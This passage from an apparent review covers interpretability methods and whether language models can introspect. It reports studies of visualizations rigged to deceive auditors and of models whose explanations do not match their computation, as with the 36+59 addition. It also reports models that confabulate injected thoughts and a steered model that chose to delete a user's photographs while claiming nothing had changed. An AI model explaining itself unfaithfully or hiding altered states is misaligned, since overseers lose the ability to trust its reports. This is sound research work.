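For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is 0 and *A* equals *F*. For an artificial image, *E* is 0, so *C* is 0 and *A* equals *D*. The new unit *A* responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualization shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues could make the visualizations of units in the last layer show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. When they replaced all the visualizations in that layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier this method uses occasionally made a mistake. A second method, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly the same visualization without changing its accuracy.

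Freiesleben and König discuss similar tricks against other explanation methods and argue that the methods are still correct about what they describe. Likewise, the doughnut does activate unit *A* strongly. The mistake is to assume that the unit will respond to doughnuts in photographs. Hardly anybody would build such a circuit except to deceive an auditor.

More worryingly, Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks mostly process visualizations and photographs along different paths. They had reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They also proved that a visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a good deal about the network. They still consider visualizations useful for exploring a network, which seems right as long as researchers then test the resulting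 ideas on photographs.

### Readings that survived, and one that changed

Some intuitive readings have passed much harder tests. In 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied a family of units in InceptionV1 whose visualizations and most strongly activating photographs both suggested curves at particular angles. They rotated artificial curves and found that each unit responded most near its own angle, while other units responded more strongly on either side of it. They also worked out from the parameters how the network builds these detectors from simpler ones. They then set parameters by hand to build imitation curve detectors, which behaved much like the originals, a result that a misleading visualization could not explain. Curves are easier to test this way than "online scams and fraudulent emails" because they are simple enough to draw at any angle.

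Other units seemed impossible to interpret, such as one in the same network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) argued that a single neuron is not a natural unit for people to study because of such mixtures, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was largely a mistake. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now believes that no later neuron recovers it and that the pattern was ordinary generalisation, which is nearly the opposite reading of the same circuit.

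Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier figures were much lower. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

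Better tools and newer models explain some of this difference, but Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated. Watching a neuron develop during training can show that the link is real. Without that evidence, a person who expects each neuron to have one job can probably think of a link between almost any two inputs, which is the confirmation bias Freiesleben warns about.

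*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to use. AI agents experimented on neurons in a newer Qwen model and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used each description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a given passage, and it was 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

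However, random text is an easy alternative to rule out, as random labels were in the tests with adversarial patterns. For example, the description "something about ships" would distinguish text that activates a Titanic neuron from random text, but not from text that activates a ferry neuron.

The weak responses that people in the 2023 vision study found hard to predict may matter little. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero, the error measure used in training rose by only 2.9%. If weak responses do little, it matters less that the names do not fit them. This result comes from one language model, though, and may not hold for vision models.

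inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models. With the same 2.9% allowance, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if nearly all of these neurons have a clear job, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out how a model produced one word. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% figure.

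### What a unit adds to the answer

Labels usually describe what activates a neuron, which can hide what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron that responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". Someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call the neuron an arbitrary mixture, and an automatically generated description based on its activations does not mention the name.

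Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, to examine what neurons contribute. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could contribute the same thing for many different reasons.

Researchers also have less reason than before to choose between neurons and sparse autoencoders on principle. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Researchers can also use some neurons without understanding the rest. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected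 neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

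### How a language model measures a line

The feature names so far have all been ordinary human words, so it is hard to tell whether researchers found these concepts in the network or supplied them themselves. A study of line breaks is a useful contrast, because few people would have guessed its result by imagining themselves in the model's place.

Many texts, such as old emails, have lines of a fixed maximum length. A person writing a birthday card can see when the line is nearly full. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, without letters or a right-hand margin, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku still learns where to break lines. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how. In its main example, the maximum is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the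 model starts a new line.

Haiku's earliest layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens since the break by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Several attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from other positions, contribute to the estimate, and a second set of heads refines it. Someone imagining how to do this task without seeing the page might instead think of counting the letters one by one.

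The model does not store the character count as a single quantity that grows along the line, even though a simple probe could read the count from the activations almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, much as curve detectors each respond to a range of angles. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve that mostly fitted into six dimensions.

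The curve makes it easier to notice that the end of the line is near. Here is a simplified version with two dimensions. Let each character turn an arrow by 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a line width of 50 is at 100 degrees. An attention head rotates the count forward by 16 degrees, the equivalent of eight characters, and multiplies the two arrows. For arrows of length one, the product is the cosine of the angle between them:

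| Characters so far | Angle after rotation | Product with a width of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36° | 0.44 |
| 30 | 76° | 0.91 |
| 42 | 100° | 1.00 |

The product peaks when eight characters remain, and it would do so for a line of 80 characters too. Multiplying plain numbers would not work nearly as well, because 42 times 50 is 2,100 but 60 times 100 is 6,000, even though that line has 40 characters left.

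The peak in the table is broad. Haiku gets a sharper estimate of the remaining space from several heads that rotate the curve by different amounts. One of these heads alone would give similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but their combined output differs between the two cases. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word to compute whether the word fits.

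To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions that hold the count. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but hardly changed otherwise. The researchers also replaced the activation pattern for 42 characters with the pattern for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

They then looked for inputs that would disrupt the count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where the text to be counted may begin after those characters. When the researchers put "@@" into the prose of the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break, which it had originally given a probability of 79%. A person looking at the page would see at once that the line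 was still the same length. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The few that caused serious disruption were mostly related to code, such as ">>" and "}}", and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but reading the texts that most activated them did not show how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers wrapped the same prose at many widths and plotted each feature's activation against the character count. They had also chosen a task that the model does very well and whose inputs are easy to vary. Even so, they do not know exactly how Haiku works out the line width from several earlier lines. Features for more abstract concepts may be much harder to interpret.

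### From an interpretation to evidence

A label becomes more credible when it predicts responses to inputs that nobody used to choose it. To test a "wing" label, a researcher should include near misses as well as random photographs, and could use birds with folded wings, aeroplanes, and fans with a similar outline. The researcher should also include inputs that activate the unit only moderately, since the most extreme ones are the easiest to predict. An explanation that predicts something surprising, as it did with "@@", is even more credible.

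Interventions test whether the network uses what the label describes. Removing almost anything from a network can do some damage, so Gurnee and colleagues compared deleting the six counting dimensions with deleting six random ones. The damage should also be specific. If the model had become worse at predicting every kind of token, the experiment would have shown that those dimensions matter, but not that they hold a character count.

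The effect of adding a direction to the activations is harder to interpret than the effect of removing one. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on its strength. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steered the model towards one task, but towards a third, unrelated task when added together. Hewitt searched for such cases, so most directions may have more consistent effects. Still, a direction that makes a model talk about dogs when added may not mean "dog" at every strength or in every combination.

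Researchers can also run the same analysis on an untrained network of the same design. It has learned nothing, so any meaning that people find there must come from the data, the design or the method. With sparse autoencoders, the usual summary scores often fail to show whether the features reflect something the network learned, perhaps because the data already have a structure that the network's random weights preserve. A probe might also read a rough character count from an untrained network, since information about the tokens passes through it. But an untrained network cannot place line breaks, so deleting that information could not damage its ability to do so.

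## Whether language models can report their own internal states

If asked how it decides where to break a line, Claude 3.5 Haiku would give a fluent answer within seconds. It would probably do so whether or not it had any access to its own workings, because it has learned from people's descriptions of their own thinking. Anthropic's researchers needed a long series of experiments to work out how the model makes this decision.

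A fluent denial is equally weak evidence. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, and many models have learned to say that an AI has no feelings or inner states, which they can repeat without introspecting.

### Two accounts of one sum

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a well-known example of a model's explanation not matching its computation. The researchers traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. Two groups of features work in parallel. One estimates that the sum is about 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Later features combine these results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

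The method the model described is the one schools teach for addition, and the training data presumably contain many similar explanations. The method also gives the right answer, so nobody could have discovered by checking the arithmetic that the model had used a different one. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, the model gave an explanation that an outsider could have supplied.

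People are better at saying what they are thinking about than at explaining how they reached an answer. A model might likewise be able to report what it currently represents but not explain how it uses that information. Most recent experiments test the first, more modest ability.

### What a report has to show

A model's report about its own state can be accurate and grounded without coming from introspection, because the model might get the fact from the prompt, which anyone can read. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) therefore require privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states beyond what the input reveals. Song and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter version, in which the report must be more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less.

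Lindsey also requires internality, meaning that the model must not infer its report from its own output. In one trial, a model's report failed this condition after the concept "amphitheaters" was injected. The model first denied noticing anything, then wrote that its state felt like its typical amphitheaters, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

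Metacognitive representation, another of Lindsey's criteria, is harder to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. The model would not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love until it completed the sentence. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought. The concept of love does not in itself make the word "yes" more likely, so a model that answers correctly has to do more than name the concept.

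Singh and colleagues object that the extra step might be trivial. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeded some threshold. The program's reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but it would monitor itself no more than a fuse does. Researchers cannot distinguish such a rule from richer self-monitoring by looking at answers alone, so they also have to study the mechanism that produces the answers.

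### Planting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment works like this:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activation just before it replies. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The difference, *v*, is the direction for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and that some trials will be controls without an injection.
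3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. From just before this question until the end of the reply, replace the activation *h* at one layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.
5. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, says that there is an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names it correctly.
6. Run the same conversation without an injection to count false alarms.

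Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. At these rates, 100 trials with an injection and 100 without would produce 20 correct reports and no false alarms. But the other 180 trials would include 80 in which the model had missed or misnamed an injection, so a "no" from the model would be weak evidence that nothing had been injected.

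In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could take over the reply, as when one for "dust" made the model describe a faint speck of dust. Even a successful reply may include invented details. Models described injected thoughts as intrusive or unusually vivid, but Lindsey could verify only that a concept had been injected and which one.

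Telling the model about injections beforehand also helped. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the share of affirmative answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. Outside an experiment, nobody can tell a model in advance what kind of disturbance to look for.

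In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the bread direction into the activations before that word, the model said the word was intentional. This is evidence that the model used its earlier internal state to answer, and not just how well the word fitted. The result also resembles choice blindness, because the model claimed to have intended a word it had not chosen.

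### Altered prompts and altered states

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's activations are altered on exactly the trials where its state is unusual. A model that could detect only that something was unusual, and not that its activations had been altered, would therefore pass. To separate these two abilities, Singh and colleagues added "gaslighting" trials, which leave the activations alone but use a prompt that tells the model it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

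Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, detected some injections and raised very few false alarms, as in Lindsey's results. But they also labelled many of the gaslighting trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added the option of answering that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

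The experiment shows that a model may say somebody has tampered with its activations when it has only been given an odd prompt, so such a statement should not be taken literally. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that these models cannot introspect. A system could represent its own state correctly without knowing where the state came from, as a person may notice a bad mood without knowing the cause.

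Their other criticism concerns a test that Ji-An and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers record a model's activations for sentences about ethical or unethical acts, train a probe on them, and sort the sentences into two classes by the probe's output. They then show the model some sentences labeled by class and ask it to label new ones. A model could succeed by noticing that one class contains the unethical acts, so success doesn't establish that it knows its own activations.

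To rule this out, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new classes still depended on the model's activations but no longer had an obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell to little better than always choosing the more common class. In a related test, a simple classifier given only the model's representations of the words before any layer had processed them did as well as the model itself. The original result therefore required no privileged access. The low score after shuffling is weaker evidence that the model cannot introspect, because an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions may be hard to learn from a few examples.

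### Why the answer is so often "apple"

A model that detects an injection might still fail to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. It named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these answers were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%.

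When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to name something common, concrete and pleasant, whatever had been injected. If they had partial access to the content, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They suggest that the correct answers come from the injection itself, which continues during the reply and makes the model more likely to say the injected word. In line with this, putting the injected word into the conversation beforehand helped Qwen name the concept more than it helped Qwen detect the injection.

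Even the detection might be an artefact if injections simply push models towards "yes". Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. But in *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan argues that counting answers can hide a shift. A model's preference for "yes" over "no" can be expressed as log-odds, the scale that Folke and colleagues used for people's predictions. In this invented example, an injection adds 4 to the log-odds for both questions:

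| Question | Before: log-odds | Before: chance of "yes" | After: log-odds | After: chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | 0.005% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −3 | 5% | 1 | 73% |

Only the answer to the question about thoughts would change, although the injection had the same effect on both.

Sridharan measured these shifts in 14 open models. On average, injections moved answers to the question about thoughts no further towards "yes" than they moved answers to factual questions, although some models showed large differences in either direction. Injections also tended to move confident "yes" answers towards "no", which looks more like a loss of confidence than a preference for "yes". Sridharan then asked models about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or an unrelated one, such as masquerades. No model was significantly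 more likely to answer "yes" when the concepts matched.

This fits the idea that models do not detect the content of an injection, but it doesn't show that they detect nothing. Sridharan tested injections at seven depths, whereas Lindsey's effect was strongest around a single layer, so averaging across depths could hide such an effect. Lederman and Mahowald looked at individual layers and asked much stranger control questions. With one injection setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. But at some layers, it reported injections into itself more often than it said yes to any of the control questions. A real effect remains after these controls, but it is much smaller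 than the raw detection rates suggest.

### The machinery of detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) gives evidence that detection is more than a general drift towards "yes". In Gemma-3-27B, "gate" features in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates other features soon after the layer where it occurs, and these suppress the gates. These early features differ between concepts but act on much the same gates. The model names the concept using mostly separate mechanisms in later layers, as one would expect from Lederman and Mahowald's results.

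Macar and colleagues also tested whether a single direction in activation space could explain the affirmative answers. They drew pairs from concepts that the model detected well, and for 23.3% of these pairs, both adding and subtracting the difference between the two concepts produced a "yes". If a single direction explained the answers, at most one of the two should have done so.

The ability appears to come from post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before this stage, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, tested at successive stages of training, the false alarms disappeared when developers trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Post-training also seems to suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests,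 Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's failure to report an internal state may therefore partly reflect how its developers trained it to answer.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) responded to several of the objections with a test that doesn't involve a yes-or-no question. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for its first token, before the model had written anything it could use as a clue. Three models from different families found the right position 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, for concepts chosen because the models located them well. When the researchers put the concept's name into the text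 instead of injecting the concept, the models seldom picked it out.

Zou and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from other runs. A group of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" influenced which position it reported. In one experiment, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position (say, 3) and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another (say, 7). The models reported the router heads' position in about 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%.

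A general bias towards "yes" is therefore unlikely to explain the reports in this task. The reply to Singh and colleagues depends partly on how introspection is defined. Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the anomaly into words. Singh and colleagues require a representation that is about another representation, and a few heads that respond to a disturbance may not meet that standard.

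The information needed for this kind of task is also easy to obtain. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences in a list, then compared how well the model and a simple probe could identify the sentence. Before any training, when the model's parameters were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, where chance was 11%, so the network's design was enough to carry some information about the change to the place where the model answers. Early in training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model was at chance. By the end of the training they studied, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

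Half of these injections were random directions with no meaning. The model located 89.6% of the injections on average, so it must have located at least 79% of the random ones, even if it located every meaningful one. The task therefore measures whether a model can use a conspicuous trace. Rubin and colleagues point out that a model that succeeds at this may still fail at more useful kinds of self-report, such as faithfully explaining its reasoning.

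### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

An injected state can have serious effects and still go unreported. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction that other researchers had derived by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Ferrara added it to three open models during neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials, and its standard version always answered that nothing had changed. Keeping the direction active during the question and the answer made little difference.

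A probe could distinguish the pain condition from the sadness condition with at least 98% accuracy at the point where the models began their reports, so the information was present. The direction also influenced the models' behavior. Given a choice between a button described as deleting a user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16–29% with the sadness direction.

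"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction. It led models to write words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain, so a model that didn't call it pain was not necessarily wrong. But the answer that nothing had changed was wrong whatever the direction represents. Ferrara also trained small additions to the two smaller models, which then named the condition correctly on every new task, so the information could have reached their reports. All three models are older than Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which did best in Lindsey's tests, and newer models may report more.

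### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can also test privileged access without altering a model's activations, by checking whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour, so that both had the same evidence. The first model's predictions were still more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain.

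Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models about their knowledge of language. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and the researchers used these probabilities to measure which sentences each model treats as grammatical. They also asked the models directly whether sentences were grammatical. If the models had privileged access, each model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities, but they did not. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the two studies and calls the overall evidence mixed.

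The results are compatible because Binder's models were specially trained to predict themselves, while Song's were not. Singh and colleagues add that a model can predict its own behaviour by simulating it. If someone asks what I would order in a restaurant, I can imagine reading the menu and see what appeals to me. Having my own tastes helps me answer, but I don't need to inspect how they work. Similarly, a model can run the hypothetical question through its own network, which an outsider does not have.

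The advantage of a self-report might also be visible inside the network. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained a model to make choices for invented characters with random preferences. For example, Gregor Samsa might care more about a washing machine's noise than its price. The researchers never told the model these preferences, but later asked it to state them as numbers. Early in training, its choices matched the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its statements matched its choices only weakly (0.25). With more training, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the preferences.

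Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. For each model, they measured how much each part of the trained additions contributed to choosing and to describing. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. This suggests that the accurate models partly used the same stored information for both tasks, as grounding requires. Unlike most such tests, this one does not require knowing beforehand whether the report is true. The experiment does not answer the objections to concept injection, because it concerns lasting preferences, and a model that can report those may still be unable to report what is happening in its activations now.

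### The Jacobian lens

All these tests start with a model's report and look for a state behind it. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* took the opposite approach, looking for the states that a model is in a position to report. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to find which words the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if an activation changed slightly.

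Let *h* be the activation at some layer and position, and *h*′ the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative ∂*h*′/∂*h* is a table of numbers that gives how much each entry of *h*′ changes for a small change in each entry of *h*. The researchers averaged this table over many positions and 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

To read an activation, they multiply it by *J* and then treat the result as if it came from the last layer:

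lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here, norm rescales the list of numbers, *W* is the model's own table for turning a final activation into a score for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. An activation may lead to a word in one text for incidental reasons, so averaging across many contexts identifies the words it tends to make the model produce.

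Each word in the vocabulary gets its own direction at each layer. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

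They then took directions for whole concepts, obtained in much the same way as Lindsey's, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only 6–7% of the direction's variance, which makes it about a quarter as long as the whole, since variance is proportional to the square of length. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part, 5% with the remainder and 88% with the pure word directions.

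Some of this follows from the method, which looks for directions that affect what the model says. More surprisingly, the same directions also affect reasoning that the model never puts into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. A report that draws on the J-space can therefore reflect information the model uses in its reasoning.

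### Information that a model uses but does not name

Much of the information a model uses never enters the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage set in the past. When they asked it to predict the next word, it chose one that fitted the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The model used the tense both times but put it in reportable form only when the question required it.

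Even when a concept is in the J-space, the model may not be using that copy of it. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
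| Say whether a passage with one French sentence changes language | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, the model wrote fluent Spanish but said that the passage was French. The line-break task gave a similar result. Character counts appeared in the lens when the model was asked for the length of the line, which it gave as 46, but not when it only had to continue the text. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines when continuing the text.

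A serious difficulty for self-reports is that even an accurate one can mislead about how the model produced its behavior. When a model correctly reports that a line has 46 characters, its answer depends on an internal count, but that count is a copy made for answering the question. The model relies on something else to break the line. If it reports that it broke the line because it had counted 46 characters, it names the right quantity but misleads about how it used that quantity. The addition of 36 and 59 may be a more extreme case, in which the model's explanation describes steps it did not take.

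### Outside opinions, and whose report it is

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The commenters include the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind the study. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised unconscious processes, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a "global workspace" that makes it available to all these processes.

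Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark finding because an analogue of the workspace emerged without anyone building it in. They also compare its limits to those of human introspection, which mostly reaches slow, step-by-step thought. People invent explanations for the rest, as in choice blindness, and Dehaene and Naccache think the model's account of its addition may be the same kind of failure. Their enthusiasm is unsurprising, since the study supports their own theory, but they also list important differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and loops of activity keep it there. A language model has no such loops within a single pass, and the evidence for sudden entry in models is still incomplete.

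Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicated some of the findings on an open model. He considers the lens a useful but rough approximation of a model's working memory. It is useful for forming hypotheses about what a model is doing but less reliable for confirming them, and it can miss concepts that don't correspond to a single vocabulary entry.

Some philosophers would say that none of this is introspection, whatever the mechanism. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) defend a "lightweight" notion on which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. These philosophers would object that introspection is a subject's knowledge of its own mind, and that a causal link between a state and a report doesn't guarantee that there is a subject. When a person says "I was looking at the wheels", "I" refers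 to the person who looked. When a language model says it, "I" might refer to the network, to a single conversation or to the assistant character that developers have trained it to play.

The experiments give some support to this worry. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma reported injections most reliably in its usual role as an assistant. When they asked it to continue a story about an AI that examines its own state, it also reported injections that had not happened. Dehaene and Naccache note that a model has no body and keeps no memories between conversations, so any self it has must be very different from a person's.

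A system's reports about what information it takes in and uses can be useful even if the system is not conscious. A car's oil light, for example, can correctly indicate low oil pressure, and drivers can rely on it because engineers have compared it with the actual pressure. A model's statements about itself need the same kind of check for each kind of state they describe.

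## What vision-language models say about their own seeing

Vision-language models often comment on their own seeing during ordinary tasks. One may write "let me check the figure again" halfway through a geometry problem, or begin an answer about an X-ray with "I see a fracture". These remarks are easier to test than reports of injected thoughts, because a researcher can change the picture as well as the activations. If a remark depends on the picture, swapping or removing the picture should change it.

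### "Let me check the figure again"

A model can't look back at the page as a person would, but it can draw on its image tokens again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models do even that. Their method, VisualSwap, works like this:

1. Show the model a picture, such as a triangle with one side marked 5, and let it reason about a question in writing.
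2. Add "Wait, let me check the image again" to the end of its reasoning.
3. Replace the picture with a nearly identical one that has a different answer, such as the same triangle with the side marked 7.
4. Let the model continue, with the new picture and its old reasoning as input.

The model succeeds if its final answer fits the new picture. Shi and colleagues made 800 pairs of pictures by using an image generator to alter details in mathematical and academic questions, and confirmed that people can reliably see the differences. All 15 models they tested did much worse than when they saw the new picture without any earlier reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of four models. "Thinking" versions are trained to reason at length before they answer.

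| Model | New picture alone | Swap after "let me check" | Swap with a user's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

In the last column, a user told the model to look at the image again after it had finished reasoning. This nearly restored the largest model's accuracy, so that model could use the new picture. The old reasoning was equally long in both cases, so its length can't fully explain the failure, although accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of it.

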